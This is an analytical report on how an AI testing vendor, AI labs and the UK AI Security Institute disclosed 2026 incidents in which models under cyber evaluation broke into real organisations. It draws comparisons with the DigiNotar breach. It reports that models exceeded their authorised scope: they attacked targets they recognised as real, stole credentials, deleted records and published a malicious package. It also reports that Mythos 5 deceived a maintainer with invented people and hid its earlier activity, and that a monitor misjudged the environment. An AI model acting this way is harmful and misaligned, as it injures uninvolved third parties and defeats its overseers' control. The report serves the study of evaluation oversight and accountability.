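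Competition is therefore most likely to corrupt an assessor when the party being assessed pays and mistakes take a long time to surface. Both conditions are present in AI testing. More vendors could still bring lower prices, better tools or spare capacity when one vendor fails. But there is little reason to expect competition to make vendors more candid, and some reason to fear it would make them less so if labs prefer discreet ones.

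### DigiNotar, a company that hid its own breach

All these studies measure how lenient an auditor is towards its client, not whether it admits its own mistakes. The 2011 collapse of DigiNotar, a Dutch internet security company, is a much closer match to an AI tester letting a model escape, though it is only one case.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, usually for a fee from the website's owner. The browser accepts certificates from any authority on its list, so somebody who obtains a false certificate from any of them can impersonate the bank and read its customers' traffic. DigiNotar was one of these authorities, and it also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services.

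*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report to the Dutch government, gives the fullest account of the DigiNotar breach. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that contained its certificate servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found out on 19 July, when a routine automatic test that had been out of order started working again and found certificates that didn't match the company's records. The company cancelled the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of July it believed the problem was under control.

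ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. The Register (2011) reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, went six weeks without a warning, even though one of the false certificates impersonated Mozilla's site for browser add-ons.

DigiNotar had also missed a certificate for Google's websites, which somebody used in August to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user posted on a Google help forum about a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. DigiNotar cancelled the certificate only after it was contacted.

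Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities within days, with an exemption for certificates that served the Dutch government. It ended the exemption after the government audited the company and withdrew its assurances. Nightingale, Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, wrote in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* that the security of the system "cannot be maintained in secrecy", and made clear that the removal was permanent. On 3 September, the government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most of the remaining browser makers followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

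DigiNotar's motive for not disclosing the breach is uncertain. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker thought the company had never meant to disclose it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that its staff believed they had contained the incident. Both could be true, since a company that thinks it has contained a breach has little reason to disclose it. But the staff had weak grounds for that belief. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. Investigators identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out others. Even if DigiNotar had contained the breach, Mozilla had good reason to want to know that somebody had forged a certificate for its site.

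### What made the punishment possible

DigiNotar couldn't keep the breach secret because evidence of it was outside the company's control. A certificate names the authority that issued it, so once the Gmail user had posted the details, anyone could trace the certificate to DigiNotar.

DigiNotar also depended on a few browser makers that had no reason to protect it, since they weren't paying it for certificates and had millions of users of their own to look after. A browser maker could make DigiNotar's product nearly worthless by removing one entry from a list, without waiting for a court to find the company negligent or proving that any particular certificate was false. The company's poor records counted against it, and because nobody could rule out more false certificates, industry standards required everyone to stop trusting the authorities it ran.

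DigiNotar was also small enough for Mozilla to drop, and Mozilla (2011) told affected websites to find another vendor. In early September, somebody claimed online to have broken into several other certificate authorities. Gutmann (2011) remarked in a mailing-list message, *DigiNotar Certificate Hierarchy*, that some of these might be too big to fail. Mozilla responded more mildly this time, asking the authorities it recognised to audit their systems, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach* (2011). The claims were unproven, which may be enough to explain the milder response, but dropping a large authority would also have broken far more websites.

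DigiNotar's bankruptcy can't be attributed to its silence alone. An intruder had controlled all of its certificate servers, which might have ruined the company even if it had told everyone on 19 July. If so, it had little to lose by keeping quiet. Harsh punishment encourages disclosure only when an honest company can expect noticeably better treatment than a secretive one. DigiNotar is also famous because it got caught, so its case can't show how often secrecy succeeds.

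### How far this applies to AI testing

The Gujarat finding that applies best to AI evaluation is that the same firms reported differently under different rules. So a vendor's reports aren't necessarily reliable just because its staff have good character or technical skill. Price may also be a useful warning sign. If a lab pays too little to cover the hours needed to check the network and read the transcripts, one could reasonably suspect that the vendor isn't doing all of that work.

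The pressure towards leniency is probably weaker in AI testing, though. A driver with a faulty car just wants it to pass, whereas a lab can use an accurate result to fix its model or avoid releasing something dangerous. New York's garages also had little to compete on besides leniency, while AI vendors can offer better tests, faster work or scarcer expertise. But these differences are less reassuring when the failure is the vendor's own, because a lab needs to know that a model has escaped from a test but gains little from the public knowing.

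Random re-checks would be harder to copy. Inspectors in Gujarat typically returned about ten days after the auditor, when the factory was still producing waste they could sample. Rerunning an AI test may not reproduce an escape, so an inspector would have to examine the original logs or test the network restrictions directly. DigiNotar's altered logs show why a vendor would need to store its records where neither an intruder nor its own staff could change them without detection. Gujarat also had a regulator that received every audit and could shut a factory down. An inspector who found a breach at an AI vendor would need somebody with comparable powers to report it to.

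The comparison with DigiNotar is weakest on how failures are exposed and punished. The fraudulent certificates carried DigiNotar's signature, but an organisation that finds an AI model in its systems gets no signed record naming the vendor. The volunteer who rejected the AISI model's code didn't get one either.

Labs come closest to having the browser makers' power, since a few of them could take away most of a vendor's work. But they are the vendor's paying clients, and their own models broke into other people's computers. Mozilla could denounce DigiNotar without admitting any fault of its own, whereas a lab that publicly drops a vendor over an escaped test has to explain its own model's actions. No outsider could end Irregular's business by removing the company from a list, whatever effect the 2026 incidents had on it.

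## What happened in Irregular's tests and who was told when

Irregular appears to have been unaware of its failure for about six months, until a client found it. Irregular then told its other clients within days, but the public didn't learn until September that all four labs were involved. DigiNotar, by contrast, knew about its breach for almost six weeks before a stranger exposed it.

### Two faults in the tests

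Irregular's capture-the-flag tests were supposed to run offline, and Anthropic and OpenAI both told their models so, but the machines had internet access. At a Bloomberg conference in London in November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the tests ran without their isolation controls configured and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

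The other fault was that Irregular's engineers invented a company for the model to attack and didn't notice that a real website had the same name. Irregular says that the site was little known and that its initial check missed it. Someone can also take an unused name after engineers write a scenario, so Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run.

The open connection was a more serious fault than the badly chosen name because it was dangerous whatever the target was called. The name would have been harmless on a sealed network, and it played a part in only one of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, each of which came from a different scenario. Irregular traces the whole issue to a single scenario, which fits the attacks on the company with that name but not Anthropic's other two cases.

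The labs' instructions probably contributed. Anthropic conceded in a September assessment that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular points out that the models had the internal addresses of their intended target, but giving a model those addresses doesn't forbid it from trying others. Part of the simulation may have been broken too. In two of the July incidents, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching the machine it was meant to attack.

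### What the models reached

Anthropic has published the most detail. In four runs, its Claude Opus 4.7 model broke into the real company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning identified the company as real, but the model continued.

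Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

In the third July incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the transcript, and it kept attacking in most of these reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

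In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as unauthorised administrator access. Anthropic attributes all four incidents to "the same evaluation partner" and had named Irregular in the first three, so the fourth also took place in an environment that Irregular built.

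OpenAI's case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 one. OpenAI says its model broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for running the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data by 4 August, when OpenAI published its account, but the audit was still going on.

At Meta, the model was a prerelease version of Muse Spark 1.1. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relayed a source's claim that it had changed the other company's internal systems. EconoTimes reports that Meta later gave a similar account, saying the model exploited a vulnerability in early July, accessed information and altered a website's database. Meta released the model on 9 July, judging its remaining risks "moderate or lower" in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Irregular didn't tell its clients about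 the fault until late July, so Meta presumably didn't know about the break-in when it released the model.

Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies in May. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) reports that Google's models stopped once they recognised they were attacking a real website, but gives no source.

The labs' figures add up to at least nine affected organisations, but the true number may be smaller. Irregular says the incident with the shared name involved several of its customers, and that different models targeted the same domain. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked therefore probably owns the website in OpenAI's account, and some of Meta's and Google's cases may involve it too.

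### From discovery to disclosure

Anthropic discovered the fault while checking its own cyber evaluations in response to an unrelated accident, the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. It began reading transcripts on Thursday 23 July, found signs of internet access and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. It told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July.

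Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Constantin relays Irregular's claim that it told the labs in late July. This is consistent with The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), which reports that Google was notified at the end of that month.

Anthropic went public on 30 July. OpenAI followed on 4 August with a statement that also covered AISI's separate incident. Meta confirmed the break-in alongside press reports. Accounts of when it did so differ by a day, and the earlier date, 5 August, is better supported. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a news report that Meta's spokesperson confirmed the break-in on Wednesday, which was 5 August. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, used the same date in a letter to Meta's chief executive. Fortune (2026) dates the first press report to Thursday 6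 August and Meta's confirmation to after that report.

Irregular published its own account on 14 August, saying it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment first. Google had not yet commented. Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after press reporting. It had judged that the break-ins did not require public disclosure.

| Case | When the runs took place | When the lab knew | When the lab went public | Time the lab took |
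|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September | Days or weeks |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Early July | Late July | 5 or 6 August | About a week |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

Irregular behaved roughly as disclosure theory predicts for a vendor with well-informed clients and a poorly informed public. It told OpenAI within two days but took 18 days to publish anything of its own. The first three labs spoke publicly within a week of each other, much as the banks did after Citibank. Google stayed silent for longer, at least partly by choice, so Irregular isn't solely to blame for the longest delay.

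Irregular's reason for not naming a fourth client weakened over time, though. On 7 August the company told Martin that it was still investigating. Its cofounder Omer Nevo then told Globes, in an interview that seems to predate the news about Google, that Irregular had finished its analysis. By then the investigation no longer explained the silence. Irregular may have stayed silent because Google wanted it to, or because a shorter list of affected clients was in its own interest.

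### Who found the fault

Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's monitoring detected it. Irregular writes that it "identified" the stray interactions "as part of our review", but later in the same statement writes that it acted "after working with one of our customers". These accounts are compatible if Anthropic found the fault and Irregular then searched its logs and found the other labs' cases. The dates fit that reading, since Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The headline on Constantin's article, in which Irregular told four labs, is therefore wrong about one of them, because Anthropic told Irregular.

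Anthropic gains from being seen as the discoverer, and it stressed that its review was proactive. But its account gives specific dates, which Irregular hasn't publicly disputed. If that account is right, Irregular's silence before 27 July is evidence of weak checking by both companies rather than of understating, because Irregular didn't yet know of any failure to report. Anthropic held transcripts showing its own models' break-ins for months without noticing.

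The speed of Anthropic's review also weakens Irregular's argument that stray runs are very hard to find. Once Anthropic looked for internet access, it took two days to find three incidents among 141,006 runs. Irregular could have run a similar search at any time, although it may not have thought to before the Hugging Face disclosure.

Time was probably short during the tests. Anthropic says that each of the stray runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular typically delivers results within 48 to 72 hours. If that period includes the runs, a 34-hour run would leave as little as 14 hours for reading its transcript. This makes Lahav's remark about time pressure believable, at least for reading transcripts.

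The January incident raises a further doubt about Irregular's checking. On 14 August, Irregular said it had reviewed "all relevant logs" in response to the fault. Anthropic says it found the January run itself, some time in August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. Perhaps Irregular didn't check logs from as far back as January, or missed the run, or found it and told Anthropic privately.

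METR may be able to settle this. Anthropic has agreed to give it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it, for an initial eight weeks. But that agreement doesn't by itself give METR access to Irregular's logs.

### When the runs happened and when Irregular fixed the fault

Constantin dates all the incidents to May, which fits only Google's. Anthropic's go back to January, and Meta's was in early July. The connection was therefore open, continuously or on and off, for about six months. All four labs' cases may well have come from the same fault, as Irregular says, but calling them one issue gives little idea of how long the fault lasted.

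Irregular says that it had resolved the issue before the first public disclosure on 30 July. In November, Lahav said that the company fixed the problem the same day. If this means 27 July, the day Irregular heard from Anthropic, the two statements agree. It can't mean the day the fault arose, because the stray runs were spread over half a year. On 4 August, OpenAI reported that Irregular had paused the evaluations, added safeguards and begun remediation. This also fits with a same-day fix, because closing a connection takes much less time than repairing the damage.

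Anthropic's timing is harder to defend. It saw signs of trouble on a Thursday, knew on Friday that its models had broken into three organisations, and told Irregular on Monday. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations, but Irregular could have kept running the same environment for other labs over the weekend. No lab has said that a stray run happened in those four days, although OpenAI hasn't said when its run happened.

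### How rare the incidents were

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or one in 23,501. That rate is a poor estimate of how often a model breaks out when the connection is open. The 141,006 runs are all those in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access, and the network may have been properly closed in many of them. If only a tenth had a live connection, the rate among those would be about one in 2,350.

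The count of six was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. That set included the January run, which brings the total to seven. The denominator of the fraction also has to increase to include the missed transcripts.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. That is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many more, although the reviewer was one of its own models. The 481 million figure is useless as a denominator for an incident rate, because it includes training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

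Irregular gave its figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations without a count of incidents or simulations. The labs' reports allow a rough check. Anthropic has reported seven stray runs, and OpenAI, Meta and Google must each have had at least one, for a total of at least ten. For the figure to be correct, Irregular must therefore have run more than 100,000 advanced simulations. That is plausible for a company that runs thousands for each model, but it would take 20 batches of 5,000. The figure dates from August, and Irregular may not have counted the January run.

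Neither company has published the most useful number, which is how often models attacked the real company in the scenario that used its name. Opus 4.7 attacked it four times. That would be a rate of 0.4% if it ran the scenario 1,000 times, or 4% if it ran it 100 times. Both are far higher than 1 in 10,000, and a vendor that had measured either rate would have had much less reason to call the problem a needle in a haystack.

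### What the affected organisations knew

No affected organisation is known to have recognised what had happened before a lab or Irregular contacted it. PyPI's automated security system removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic still had to tell PyPI where the package had come from.

Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic notified the first two organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. The earliest of the July cases was by then about three months old. The third organisation took longer to reach. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected, including whoever owned the systems its model entered in January, who had waited at least six months. OpenAI and Irregular both said in August that the affected parties had been informed, but didn't say when or by whom. The three companies in Google's case can't have heard from Google before the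 end of July, some two months after the break-ins.

Meanwhile, these organisations had no particular reason to change the credentials the models had taken or to fix the weaknesses the models had used to get in. In Anthropic's July cases, those weaknesses were basic, such as poor passwords, and an ordinary criminal could have used them just as easily.

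## How the vendor's, labs' and government institute's disclosures compare

The affected organisations learned what happened in the 2026 break-ins from the labs or from Irregular. The public learned mostly from the same sources, and partly from journalists. Nearly every account therefore comes from someone with a reason to be embarrassed. Anthropic and AISI wrote long technical reports, Irregular and OpenAI wrote one post each, and Meta and Google mostly answered reporters.

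The table sets their accounts side by side. OpenAI also wrote about AISI's incident, but its column covers only the one at Irregular.

| | Irregular | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | No total, only a rate of under 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations | Four incidents, seven runs | One website, number of runs not given | One company | Three companies | One incident, 10 of 122 runs, 19 actions |
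| Dates of the runs | Not given | January, then from April | Not given | Early July | May | 25 to 28 July |
| Models named | None | An early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an unnamed research model | None | Muse Spark 1.1 | Gemini | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who found the problem | Irregular's own review, after work with a client | Anthropic | Irregular told it | Irregular told it | Irregular told it | AISI's security team |
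| Cause | Internet access left on by mistake, and an invented name that matched a real one | At first a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding, later also the models' misbehaviour | A misconfigured test environment | Same fault, according to Irregular | Same fault, according to Irregular | Open internet access, weak monitoring, faulty instructions, a persistent model |
| Harm to outsiders | Credentials taken, live database reached | User data copied in bulk, records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems | None found beyond the site's own data | Information accessed, database altered | Three companies' systems entered | None found, apart from limited effects |
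| Telling those affected | Done, no dates | First two on 27 July, all by September | Done, no dates | No date known | Not before the end of July | GitHub before 4 August, others contacted |
| Evidence released | None | One transcript, several experiments | None | None known | None known | Technical report, later experiments |
| Outside review | None announced | METR | None announced | None known | None known | METR |
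| Fixes an outsider could check | A promised white paper | Requirements for testing partners | A promised review of outside testing | None known | None known | Internet access no longer standard |

The public can check few of these fixes. Anyone will be able to see whether Irregular publishes its white paper, but a paper on good practice can't show that Irregular's own machines are offline. Anthropic now makes partners meet set requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. That gives Anthropic a reason to check its vendors, but the public would still have to take Anthropic's word for the result.

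### What Irregular left out

In the summary that opens its August post, Irregular wrote that every public disclosure after 30 July concerned the "same underlying issue" as the first, and that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its three incidents came from three different scenarios.

Both statements can be true if "the issue" means only the incident with the shared company name, which Irregular later says it will mainly discuss. But then the summary leaves out the other two incidents, the malicious package that 15 outside systems ran and the scan of about 9,000 targets that ended in a break-in. If "the issue" means the open internet connection, the summary covers all three incidents, and its claim of a single scenario is wrong. Someone who read only the summary would probably have understood "the issue" in the wider sense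 and concluded that one unlucky name explained everything that happened.

Irregular says it kept this narrow focus because the labs had already described the incidents, so it would concentrate on its own evaluations and environments. But the package incident started in one of those environments. According to Anthropic, the model found a document there that told a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist on the real public registry. Anyone with internet access could therefore claim the name. This was much the same mistake as with the invented company, whose made-up name was harmless only while the environment was cut off from the internet. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run covers websites and domain names, so it might not catch an unclaimed package.

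The post is also vague about scale. Irregular writes of "a few interactions", "a handful of cases" and "a small fraction of cases". Its only figure for the incidents is a rate. Calculating that rate requires at least rough counts of incidents and simulations, so Irregular presumably had both but didn't publish them.

Irregular's account of the harm mentioned extracted credentials and access to a production database, but not that a model had deleted records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made the deletion public in September. The deletion surely mattered to the company that lost the records, but Anthropic's own July post had left it out too, even though Anthropic held the transcripts of all four runs. Perhaps neither Irregular nor Anthropic had noticed it yet. OpenAI, relaying Irregular's findings, wrote that there was no known impact "beyond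 the affected site's own data", which doesn't rule out harm to that data.

Irregular admitted that its staff had left internet access on unintentionally and had missed the name clash, and it wrote that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents. It also volunteered that one model had reached a second website with a similar name and picked up credentials publicly posted there. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had mentioned this second site. The detail is small, but it suggests that Irregular did more than confirm what its clients had already revealed.

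Irregular barely blamed the models, though a vendor protecting its own reputation would be expected to. It wrote that the incident showed nothing "particularly notable" about the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic, its client, judged its own models more harshly and called their conduct misaligned. Irregular may have wanted to keep its clients happy, or it may just have agreed with what Anthropic was saying in July.

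Irregular was more critical of the company its tests had harmed, saying the company's website "lacked several common security practices". That seems to be true, but the company had no part in the test, and its poor passwords don't make it responsible for Irregular's network. Irregular also said it had no evidence of any breach of its customers' systems or leak of their data, and those customers are the labs.

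### Irregular's reasons

Irregular said it had timed its post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. That is a respectable reason to wait, and its contracts may have required it to. Publishing first could also have exposed a weakness while a client was still trying to warn the affected company.

It doesn't account for the word "all", though, because Irregular knew that Google was affected and had not yet commented. Perhaps it counted only clients involved in the shared-name incident, or only those that had decided to comment. Either way, an ordinary reader would have concluded that every affected client had come forward, which was false. This is harder to reconcile with candour than anything else in the post. A duty of confidence to Google would explain why Irregular didn't name a fourth client, but not why it implied that there wasn't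 one, since it could have written "the customers that have commented".

Irregular was more open in private than in public. On 4 August, OpenAI wrote that Irregular had also communicated about "related incidents involving other labs" from the same test environment. Only Anthropic had made a public disclosure by then, so Irregular had apparently told at least one client, though only in outline, that other labs had the same problem.

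Irregular also gave its ongoing audit as a reason for not publishing a total. That is a good reason to withhold a final total, but a poor one for withholding a provisional count. Anthropic published a count of three incidents after a week and corrected it to four in September. The correction was embarrassing, but readers had a number in the meantime and could see how it changed.

Irregular's point about monitoring is that stray runs look much like the legitimate hacking around them. This bears on how hard the incidents were to find, but not on what Irregular published after finding them. Irregular has a better case on transcripts, which it thinks testers should share only under a framework agreed in advance. Transcripts can contain a client's secrets and an affected company's data. AISI and Anthropic agreed such terms for their joint work on AISI's incident, letting a few researchers at each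 read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones. The results came out almost three months after the event. Nobody could fairly have expected Irregular to do the same in two weeks.

Irregular became more forthcoming over time. Its August post mentioned short turnarounds only as background, but in November Lahav volunteered a more damaging account of how the company works when he remarked on time pressure.

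### The AISI incident

AISI tests some of the same models but doesn't depend on the labs for income. In July 2026 it was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one by running seven models through them a total of 122 times. AISI says it had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

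Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these. Its most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI tools to run them. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

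The other two actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the model reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server holding attack code to the internet. The server didn't work as intended, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun as early as 25 July. AISI concedes that it detected the activity after the fact, through general security monitoring, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

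AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after finding the problem and only a day after telling OpenAI. Irregular told OpenAI about its own fault more quickly but took much longer to tell the public. With only one case from each organisation, these differences could easily be due to chance.

#### How AISI counted and explained it

AISI's headline figure of 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, is an average over seven very different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone, which overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs went as intended, which is true overall but generous for a test in which one model overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. AISI did publish the figures readers need to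 work this out.

AISI also gave wrong instructions in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended scope. AISI points out that other agents went outside the scope even with correct instructions. It counted the models' actions exactly, but in its public summary it says only that the instructions were wrong in "a number of runs".

AISI added that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited this quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. OpenAI gives slightly more detail, reporting that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and put several systems off limits, but didn't explain what the agents could do with the internet connection.

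These are substantial admissions, and AISI made them within a week. But it also wrote that it was "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and that this was exactly the kind of behaviour it existed to uncover. It said the behaviour had surfaced "in a controlled evaluation", an odd description of a test in which fake people targeted a real programmer. Even without a fee at stake, a public body has a reputation and a budget to protect, and evidently it can still be tempted to present a failure kindly.

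AISI then checked old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned around 40,000 of them, containing close to four million messages.

#### The October follow-up

On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which introduced the institute's study, stressed that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, but the study itself is about the model.

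Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the most serious run and stopped it just before the model submitted its malicious code. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would do harm.

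After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

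This supports AISI's claim that its faulty instructions weren't the whole explanation. But when the researchers added a section explicitly telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly concerned about those three. Still, the result suggests that an explicit rule, which AISI hadn't given its agents in July, might have prevented most such attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because a tester would normally put the rule in the initial instructions, not in a summary halfway through.

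In its September experiments, Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model attacked much less often. A better prompt from Anthropic, Irregular's client, might therefore have prevented the shared-name incident, for which Irregular most obviously deserves blame.

AISI reported another mistake in December, when two OpenAI models broke through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Disclosing this weakened AISI's own headline result, but the error was confined to a simulation, so it was much easier to admit than a test that had reached real people.

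### The labs by the same standard

Anthropic published the most, and some of it was wrong. In July it concluded that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). That conclusion suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since it sells the model and had hired someone else to build the environment. Anthropic shared the blame for the operational failure and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

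Some facts in the same post, however, could have led a reader to conclude that the models had behaved badly. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on, and that Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. One of Anthropic's grounds for cautious optimism was that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real, but the company later conceded that this may have been luck.

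In September Anthropic withdrew the July conclusion, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It also reported that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor it had recently built would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

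These admissions were against Anthropic's interest, which makes them more believable. But they are weaker evidence of candour because AISI had by then published its own account of Mythos 5 and METR was about to read the transcripts. A lab that expects outsiders to reach the harsher conclusion benefits from publishing it first. The September assessment also included a result that favoured Anthropic. In a simulated version of the package scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

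Anthropic's wider search found nothing else of similar severity, but that may not have settled the number of incidents either. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). The disclosure doesn't necessarily contradict the search result, since Anthropic could reasonably regard failed attempts as less severe, and the tests may have come after the search. But it does show that the number of incidents reported depends heavily on what Anthropic means by "similar severity".

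OpenAI's August post is the most uneven in detail. For AISI's incident, OpenAI named the model, described both of its unsanctioned actions and explained what the instructions had allowed. For Irregular's incident, in which an OpenAI model had broken into somebody's website, it did not give the model's name, the date or the number of runs. OpenAI must have known, or could easily have found out, which model it was. But it published within a week, and it may have been waiting for Irregular's audit before giving more detail.

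Outsiders later found other cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes research that uncovered attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers also suggested that the agents might have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as recently as September. These cases are evidence about OpenAI's disclosures rather than a vendor's, but they make it harder to treat the labs as honest and the vendor as evasive.

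Google withheld its incidents for about seven weeks while three other labs were disclosing theirs. It judged that it didn't have to tell the public, and legally it may well have been right, but a vendor that had done the same would have looked very bad.

### What METR's review has added

Anthropic came across the January incident while assembling material for METR's review, before METR had read any transcripts. It isn't clear that anyone would have gone back to those runs otherwise. The Gujarat auditors likewise seem to have become more accurate once they knew that someone might re-check their readings.

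The agreement's first term would have ended around early November, but Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR is to investigate all four incidents. It will also review AISI's, for which the institute is supplying transcripts.

How far readers can rely on such a review depends on its terms. METR had already investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, which was not a vendor's test. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one person from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

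However, the investigators could not choose what to examine. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents from training. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs were also out of scope. These limits applied even though METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's terms are wider in that they give METR access to transcripts from other periods, which lets it check the count as well as the explanation. Irregular has not announced a comparable review of its own logs.

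### Trajectory Labs

In October 2026 another vendor's test reached outsiders, and this time the affected party gave its own account. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The agents didn't access any private data.

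The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack. Most of the promises made after the summer's incidents concerned cyber tests. OpenAI, for example, said it would review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, but an alignment test might not look like one.

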